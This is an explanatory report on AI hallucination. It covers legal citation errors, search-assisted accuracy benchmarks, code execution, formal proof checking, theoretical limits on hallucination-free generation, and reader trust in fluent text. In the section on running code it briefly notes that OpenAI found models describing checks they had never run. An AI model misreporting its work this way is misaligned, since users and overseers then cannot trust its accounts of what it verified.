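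These figures are now a historical baseline because, as LLRX points out, they predate Lexis' Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel, which both came out in 2025. The questions were also deliberately difficult. In a later test of 210 legal questions, three newer legal tools and ChatGPT were 79 to 81 percent accurate, compared with 71 percent for lawyers, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The legal tools averaged 76 percent for the quality of their sources, and ChatGPT scored 70 percent. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part.

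Real cases cited for the wrong point have since become a large share of the known incidents in court. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, including 933 in which someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. Checking whether an authority supports a claim can take legal knowledge as well as careful reading. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that support depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the type of court and whether the source is still good law.

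Demir tested how models respond when a search doesn't turn up the right source. Models read extracts from court opinions and chose which of five descriptions matched the ruling in a cited case. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so the correct choice was a sixth option, "none". On those questions, six generative models picked a wrong description 38 to 86 percent of the time. Most were small, cheap models that did little reasoning, so the strongest models may do better.

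Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious one picked a wrong description in 30 percent of these cases, but it rejected the right description in 26 percent of the cases where there was one. The best generative model's wrong citations fell by half when its answers were accepted only if a decision model agreed. A person would check the other answers.

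### Answers with and without search

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 2,104 questions from memory and 1,884 questions with a search tool. The table shows four of the models. The share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting correct answers and abstentions.

| Model | Memory: correct | Memory: wrong | Search: correct | Search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
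| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 83.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 77.7% | 13.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5% | 55.5% | 73.2% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.9% | 9.6% |

The models' accuracy varied much less with search (60 to 84 percent) than from memory (16 to 76 percent). GPT-5 mini abstained on two-thirds of the memory questions but came within 10 points of GPT-5 on the search questions, because a small model that knows few facts can still look them up.

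The two halves of the table use different questions, so comparing them doesn't directly measure the effect of search. The researchers kept memory questions that five open models had failed, and search questions that a small Gemini model had failed without searching. For one group of search questions, they also report the accuracy of earlier Gemini models with and without search. These questions identify their subject indirectly, for instance by asking for "the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". Search raised accuracy on them only from 30 to 38 percent. The gain evidently depends on the model and the task, since search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average error rate in HalluHard.

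Another part of FACTS gives the model a document and tells it to use nothing else, so search errors can't affect the score. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2 percent, so even with the right document, models often gave answers that didn't meet the test's standard.

Search performance has improved quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55 percent fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search questions and 35 percent fewer on the memory questions. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had raised the top search score to 85.6 percent, according to Doroshenko. Models from late 2026 may well score higher.

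### Citations that misrepresent a real source

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) identifies nine ways a citation can misrepresent a scientific source. Some are simple, such as changing 30 percent to 50 percent or reversing a finding. Others take closer reading to detect. Citing a study of Twitter for a claim about all social media would be "over-generalization". In cases of "partial evidence", the source supports only part of the sentence.

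The researchers tested eight models on 1,453 citations, each paired with a passage from the cited paper. They scored each model by combining precision and recall for each category and averaging the results across categories. Every model scored above 89 percent at separating right citations from wrong ones, but none scored much above 60 percent at naming the type of error. Letting the models reason before answering raised scores for naming the error type by 13 points on average, but raised scores for separating right from wrong citations by only about one point.

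This suggests that a language model can help find suspicious citations, although the test was easier than checking a real article. The researchers supplied the relevant passage, whereas a real checker has to find it. They or other annotators had also made most of the wrong citations by altering correct ones. In 45 percent of the wrong citations, the passage contained nothing to support the claim, and these were the easiest for models to classify. Models made more errors on altered names and garbled technical terms, partly because they tended to correct the mistake silently before judging the citation.

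People make these errors too. A review cited by Liu and colleagues estimated that 25.4 percent of quotations and citations in medical journals misstated their source, with a major error in 11.9 percent. One study counted how many focus groups other researchers had used, but later papers cited it as recommending a number. The researchers checked 205 articles that cited their study and found this kind of mistake in about half. A model that retrieves an article containing the mistake could repeat it while citing the article accurately.

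### Running code and querying a database

Suppose a user asks for the total of 48 invoices. A model that writes the total directly is predicting digits, and may produce a plausible number that is slightly off. If it writes a short program instead, the computer adds the numbers exactly. Similarly, a database query returns exactly the records that meet its conditions.

A web page is a weaker check than running code because the model has to interpret the page. It can misread a true sentence through the same process that produces false ones, as happened in the Second Life case. A computer follows a program's instructions whether or not the result looks plausible. Running code also exposes some hallucinations immediately. If a model calls a function that doesn't exist, the program usually stops with an error message.

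However, exact calculation doesn't correct a wrong input. One FACTS question requires adding the birth years of three boxers who competed at the Olympics. If a model finds the wrong year for one boxer, or picks the wrong boxer, the total will be wrong even if a program adds the numbers correctly.

The program may also answer a different question from the one the user asked. A manager who wants to know how many customers left in March might get the number of cancelled accounts, which counts a customer with two accounts twice. The number is correct for the query, so nothing looks wrong. The model can then misreport the result, as OpenAI found when models described checks they had never run.

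A program can pass a thousand tests and still fail on the next input, because testing covers only the inputs someone tried. Only a proof can rule out failure on every possible input.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical reasoning written as code. The most popular is Lean, which dates from 2013. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally check every result they rely on. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* notes, for example, that the first proof of the theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify.

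Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how the AI system AxiomProver works. A researcher states a problem in ordinary language, and the model translates it into Lean and writes a proof. A separate checker then checks that every step follows from a definition, an assumption or something already proved. If any step doesn't, the checker rejects the proof, however convincing it sounds.

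The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann therefore argues in *Prediction* (2025) that hallucinations hardly matter in this kind of work. The checker will reject an invalid proof and make the AI try again, so the model can fail many times as long as it eventually succeeds. The user does have to trust the checker, but its core is small, and Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, notes in *Lean* (2026) that other programs can check the same proof independently.

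The checker also catches slips that expert readers miss. In an example from de Moura, a mathematician's published argument assumed that n was greater than 2. One step needed n − 3 to be greater than zero, which isn't true when n is 3. Lean rejected the step, and the mathematician added a footnote to the paper.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, leaving roughly 400 without it.

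OpenAI warned in its notes that results without such code might contain errors, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026). The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A plus in place of a minus is easy to overlook in a long argument, but a proof checker would reject the step that depends on it. Three withdrawals in a day don't show how many of the unchecked papers are wrong, because experts can take months to find a subtle error.

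The same method works for software. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, or collections of code that other programs use. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Such proofs used to be rare because they took so much expert work. For example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

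### When the formal statement isn't what people meant

A proof checker can confirm that a statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts lists, and writes the requirement as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The company also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

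Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the cryptography company had Claude verify the mathematics of a design called VEIL. The work uncovered a real bug, but a mistake in the definitions that everyone had taken as given made one theorem weaker than the VEIL paper's claim. Claude had proved the stronger version along the way. The team found most such problems only after it built a tool for reviewing the formal statements.

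A correct statement may also cover less than its summary suggests. For one of the libraries in Anthropic's project, the proofs show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is a much stronger guarantee than passing a thousand tests, but it doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or other kinds of security flaws. It would therefore be wrong to call the library "proven secure".

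Someone therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, since a theorem that takes a few lines to state may take hundreds of pages to prove.

### What each check guarantees

The table ranks the checks from strongest to weakest.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The statement is true in every case it covers, given its assumptions | Whether the statement and assumptions are the right ones |
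| Running code or a database query | This program gives this result for this data | Whether the data are right and the program answers the question |
| Comparing a claim with its source | The source appears to support the claim | Whether the source is right, current and applicable |
| Confirming that a source exists | Nobody invented the source | Whether it supports the claim |
| Seeing that an answer has links | The model or its software supplied links | Everything else |

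The ranking orders checks by how much they guarantee, not by how useful they are. No proof can show when a person was born, because that depends on what happened rather than on definitions. The best available check is a reliable record, such as a birth certificate, which could still be wrong.

Some claims can't be checked in any of these ways. A forecast can't be checked until the event. Nobody can look up what a historical figure privately thought, or what happened at a meeting that left no record. A source can show that someone thinks one novel is better than another, but not that it is better. Magesh and colleagues note that some legal questions are so new that no set of documents definitively answers them.

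Models write about all these subjects as readily as they add up invoices. Where no outside check exists, a reader has only the model's reasons, the judgment of experts, and the model's own estimate of its confidence. That estimate is least helpful when the model makes the same mistake every time.

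## Can accuracy be separated from fluency?

This question has three parts. The first is whether a system can write varied, fluent text that contains no false statements, which mathematicians have answered for an idealized generator. The second is whether a language model has any regard for truth, as distinct from plausibility, and philosophers disagree about this. The third is whether readers can judge a text's accuracy without being swayed by how well it reads, which psychologists have tested in experiments.

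### Avoiding falsehoods without knowing the whole truth

The mathematical work starts from a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) describe in *Language Generation in the Limit*. A generator and its opponent share a list of "languages", each of which can be any infinite set of strings. The opponent secretly chooses one language and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, but must eventually reveal them all. After each string, the generator outputs one that the opponent hasn't revealed. The generator wins if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the secret language. If that language consists of all true statements, any output outside it is a hallucination.

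The list of candidates can be infinite, but it must be possible to number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. The generator has unlimited computing time and can check whether a string belongs to any given candidate. However, it gets no feedback on whether its own outputs were right and no examples labeled as false.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) illustrates the game with whole numbers in place of sentences. One candidate language contains all whole numbers, positive and negative. Each of the others starts at some number and contains everything above it, such as "−20 and up". Suppose the opponent first reveals 5. The secret language might start at 5 or at −1,000, or have no lowest number, but every candidate that contains 5 also contains 6. So the generator can safely output 6, then 7, and so on, without ever identifying the opponent's language.

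Other lists are harder, and a generator that keeps the first candidate that fits the examples can fail. If "all whole numbers" comes first on the list, no example will ever rule it out, so the generator could output false numbers forever.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method instead looks for "critical" candidates, which fit all the examples so far and lie inside every earlier candidate on the list that also fits. Each critical candidate therefore lies inside the one before. The true language eventually becomes critical and stays critical, because the examples rule out every earlier candidate that doesn't contain all of it. The generator considers more of the list at each step and chooses its output from the last critical candidate it has found. From some point on, that candidate is either the true language or a part of it, so every output is true.

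Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this works for every list of candidates that can be numbered. A system can therefore stop stating falsehoods without learning exactly which statements are true. But the last critical candidate may keep shrinking, so that the generator draws from an ever narrower range of true statements.

### Why full coverage brings errors back

A model that only ever said "I am a language model" would never hallucinate, as Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) point out in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, but it would be useless. They asked whether a generator can avoid false output and still have breadth, meaning it can produce every true string it hasn't yet seen.

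The number game shows why this is difficult. Suppose the lowest number so far is −20, and the generator must either allow or rule out −21. If the language starts at −20, −21 is a hallucination. But if the language contains all whole numbers, ruling out −21 and everything below it excludes infinitely many true answers.

The opponent can exploit this by revealing only numbers from −20 up for a while. If the generator never rules out the lower numbers, the opponent can continue forever. The language is then "−20 and up", and the generator can always hallucinate. If the generator does rule them out, the opponent reveals −21 and starts again. If this happens at every stage, the opponent eventually reveals every whole number, and the generator wrongly narrows its range infinitely many times.

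Kalavasis and colleagues proved that the same problem affects most of the interesting lists of candidates, even when the examples are drawn at random instead of chosen by an opponent. Their proof covers any generator that writes one token at a time, including one that can use a code interpreter. Soon afterwards, *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) gave a list for which no generator of any design can have both properties.

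The later paper by Kalavasis and colleagues shows exactly when a generator can produce every true string and no false ones. The examples must eventually allow a learner to identify the true language. This requires every candidate language to have a "fingerprint", a finite set of examples that no smaller candidate inside it contains all of. "All whole numbers" has no fingerprint, since any finite set of numbers also fits the language that starts at the lowest of them. Letting the generator miss a finite number of true strings makes the task easier, but it remains impossible for the number game and many other simple collections.

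The same paper shows more generally that if the true language can't be identified from true examples alone, no generator trained only on such examples can guarantee a lower hallucination rate for the true language than for every other candidate. In the number game, a generator that outputs only numbers above −20 makes no errors whether the language starts at −20 or contains all whole numbers, so its lack of errors doesn't show that it has identified the true language.

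### Ways around the trade-off

The trade-off disappears if the generator also sees enough examples labeled as false. Kalavasis and colleagues show that breadth without hallucination is then possible for every list whose members can be numbered. In the number game, a single number labeled false rules out "all whole numbers", so the simple strategy of keeping the first candidate that fits now works. The researchers take this as evidence for the value of post-training, in which people mark some answers as bad. But the theorem assumes an endless supply of correct labels, while people rate only a tiny fraction of what a model could say and sometimes rate it wrongly.

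Asking questions also helps. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) considers a generator that has a finite list of candidate languages and can ask whether particular strings belong to the target language. Asking five questions reduces the number of examples it needs at least as much as removing the five candidates whose removal helps least.

Another way around the trade-off is to accept partial coverage. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) proposed measuring breadth as a share of the language instead of treating it as all or nothing. Kleinberg and Wei (2026) report in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* that a generator can always eventually stop making errors and still output half of the true language. They measure this share over longer and longer stretches from the start of a fixed ranking of the language's strings,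 for example by importance. Half is the most that any generator can guarantee, because the opponent reveals one string for each one the generator outputs, and the generator gets no credit for repeating revealed strings. This is consistent with the earlier impossibility result because the share counts everything the generator outputs over the whole game, while full breadth requires it to be able to output everything at a single moment.

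A generator can have high average coverage and still leave large gaps. Suppose it produces all the positive whole numbers except 1,024 to 1,034, 2,048 to 2,059, and so on, with a slightly longer gap at each power of two. It covers nearly 100 percent of any long stretch that starts at 1, yet its gaps grow without limit. Kleinberg and Wei proved that for some lists, every generator that eventually stops making errors must leave "sparse holes", which are arbitrarily large regions of the true language where it produces almost nothing. In a language model, the equivalent might be a subject that hardly ever appears in its output.

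The problem is worse when strings differ in more than one way, such as by topic and by style. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) shows that there may be no single best generator in this case. A generator that covers the truth as well as possible if one candidate is correct may have to cover it less well if another candidate is correct.

Tolerating some errors doesn't always give a generator more breadth. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let a generator keep making errors forever at a limited rate. This made some previously impossible lists manageable, but only lists too large to number. For any error rate above zero, they constructed a list that a generator can handle at that rate but not at a lower one. On another list, a generator can eventually stop making errors but covers a vanishing share of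 the language, and no amount of hallucination would increase that share.

These theorems rule out a general method that learns from true examples alone and can then say everything true and nothing false. Few users need a system that can say everything true, and in mathematics a developer can also avoid the problem by letting the model make mistakes and using a proof checker to reject them. The theorems don't predict how often a chatbot will be wrong. They assume that every string is either true or false and that all the examples are true, which isn't the case for text from the web. Success "in the limit" also means only that the errors eventually stop, so a user would never know when it was safe to stop checking.

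### The argument that chatbots produce "bullshit"

A system could avoid false statements without any regard for truth, just as a parrot might happen to have learned only true sentences. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that chatbots lack this regard and that their output is "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense.

Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true. A student who writes a confident essay about a book they haven't read is bullshitting, even if every sentence turns out to be right. Frankfurt wrote that bullshit "need not be false" (quoted in the Language Log post *ChatGPT is bullshit*, which shares its title with the philosophers' paper). The bullshitter misrepresents what they are doing. The student pretends to be reporting on the book but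 is trying to pass the course.

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Text is bullshit if its producer is indifferent to whether it is true. The producer doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone.
2. A language model produces text by estimating which words are likely to come next, and its training aims at text that resembles what people write.
3. Resembling human writing isn't the same as being true. A model's true statements are a by-product of imitating text that is often true.
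4. Connecting the model to a database doesn't change this, because the model writes its queries and its answers in the same way as any other text.
5. Therefore, chatbots are indifferent to truth, and their output is bullshit whether it is true or false.

Hicks and colleagues call this "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what one is doing. They suggest that ChatGPT may produce this too, if being designed to seem concerned with truth counts as such an intention. This part of their case is more speculative, and they are "not confident" that chatbots have any intentions at all. They also object to the word "hallucination", because it suggests that a model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it.

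### Replies to the argument

The second premise describes pretraining well but leaves out much of post-training. When developers reward a model for a math solution only if a program confirms the answer, a convincing solution with the wrong result gets no reward. Developers can also penalize wrong answers more than abstentions. In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) accepts that language models can bullshit but argues that they need not, given suitable guardrails. She writes that whether a model does so depends, as with people, on how the particular speaker is made.

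A defender of the argument can answer that training rewards whatever the grader accepts, which may not be the truth. A proof checker rarely accepts a wrong proof, but a person who has no time to look up a date may reward a plausible wrong date as much as the right one. The objection to the argument is therefore much stronger for mathematics and code than for biography or history.

Another reply is that models carry internal signals of error. Probes can often predict from a model's activations whether its answer is right. Models can also judge statements directly. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify…* describes a study that put 13,000 questions to 24 models. The most recent models were more than 90 percent reliable at telling true statements from false ones, though they had trouble with false beliefs that a user expressed in the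 first person. These results are evidence against the view that models contain only information about which words sound natural. They aren't conclusive, because true statements are usually also more plausible, so a model can score highly by picking plausible ones.

A model can also contain information about the truth without being guided by it. Frankfurt's bullshitter may know the truth and ignore it. Similarly, some of the smaller models that Nguyen and colleagues studied answered unanswerable questions even though their activations contained signs that the questions were unanswerable. Refuting the argument would require showing that these signals control what a model says.

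Another objection is that only something with aims can be indifferent to truth. A broken thermometer gives false readings, but it isn't bullshitting. If language models also lack aims, "bullshit" is the wrong word for their output. The practical question would remain whether a model gives the true answer or the most plausible-sounding one when the two differ.

### Evidence that could decide the question

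Researchers can test whether accuracy is separable from fluency by asking questions for which a model has the relevant fact but a different answer is more common in text. If models chose answers by plausibility alone, they would nearly always give the common one. On TrapQA, which uses questions of roughly this kind, leading models were usually right, but they got some questions wrong even though they could state both facts needed to answer them. Vision-language models shown animals with extra legs often gave the normal number of legs. So models often answer correctly when a wrong answer is more common in text, but not reliably.

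A more direct test would be to change the model's internal signals. Suppose researchers strengthened a feature that represents a statement as false, and the model stopped making that statement. If this worked across many subjects without otherwise changing the model's writing, it would be good evidence that a representation of truth helps control the output. Experiments that made models decline questions about famous people come close, but the signal they changed seems to represent whether a name is familiar rather than whether a claim is true.

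Training experiments could show whether regard for truth carries over to new subjects. Researchers could train two copies of a model, rewarding one for correct answers and the other for answers that people like, and compare them on subjects that neither had been trained on. If the first copy were still more accurate and abstained more sensibly, its training would have taught it something general. If its advantage disappeared, it would have learned only what earns rewards on subjects where answers are checked. The confidence selector that Terven and colleagues trained on trivia was badly overconfident on a different set of questions, which is a small reason for caution about whether such training carries over.

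On current evidence, "indifferent to truth" seems to describe pretraining fairly but to overstate the case for an assistant whose developers have rewarded checked answers. It is still unclear how far the phrase applies to such an assistant on subjects where nobody checked the answers.

### How fluent text affects readers

Whatever signals a model contains, readers usually see only its text, and people tend to believe what is easy to read. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read on a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, but not the hard-to-read ones, although the color had nothing to do with whether a statement was true. The experiment tested how easy the print was to see, so it is only indirect evidence that polished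 prose has the same effect.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities and didn't show to the participants.

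The table shows how well each separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC. The explanations were the models' default ones.

| Model | Questions | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at judging which answers were likely to be right, although the models had much better information about this. Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

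In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. Participants trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted the bare answers least. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A long explanation isn't necessarily more fluent than a short one, but it gives more reasons, which evidently made the answers more convincing.

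### When hedged wording helps

The same experiment varied how confident the answers sounded by opening them with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' trust rose with each increase in stated confidence. The researchers had assigned these openings regardless of the model's actual confidence, so the wording can make readers trust a false answer more or a correct answer less.

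Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those ratings, readers' trust was closer to the model's real accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers were reanalyzing ratings they had already collected and did not test a chatbot that chooses its own hedges. The improvement also depends on the model's confidence being informative, which is less likely on unfamiliar subjects and for errors that the model makes consistently.

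Judging the model's answers better didn't make people's own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants answered each question after reading the model's answer, and they agreed with it 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time. Most participants had no specialist knowledge of the subjects. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look it up or ask an expert.

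### Which separations researchers have shown

The strongest result is a mathematical one, that a generator with an endless supply of true examples can eventually avoid false statements and still cover half of what is true. It can cover everything only if the examples allow it to identify the full set of true statements or include enough labeled falsehoods. There is partial evidence that real models distinguish truth from plausibility, and it is strongest where developers can check answers and reward the right ones. Readers could separate accuracy from fluency to some extent when an answer's wording matched the model's confidence, but they could hardly do so from the explanations that models wrote by default.
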